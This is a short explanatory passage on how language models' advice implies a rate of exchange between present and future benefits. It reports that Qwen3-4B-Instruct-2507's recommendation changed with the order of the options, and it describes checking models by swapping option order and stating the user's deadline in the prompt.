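A model's choices can affect users even if they express no preference of its own. Mráz and Shenk point out that advice on finance, health, education and policy often weighs a sacrifice now against a benefit later. Advice on whether to take a lump sum or a pension implies some rate of exchange between present and future benefits, and so does the choice a company's purchasing agent makes between a cheap machine and a durable one.

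For such uses, consistency matters at least as much as the discount rate. Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 would have given a user with a two-year deadline the wrong recommendation when the ten-year investment was listed first, and the right one when the order was reversed. Developers can detect this by asking each question with the options in both orders, in the setting where the model will be used. They can also state the user's deadline or discount rate in the prompt, but they need to check that the model follows it. Only 2 of the 12 models in Mazyaki and colleagues' study responded strongly to a plain instruction about time.
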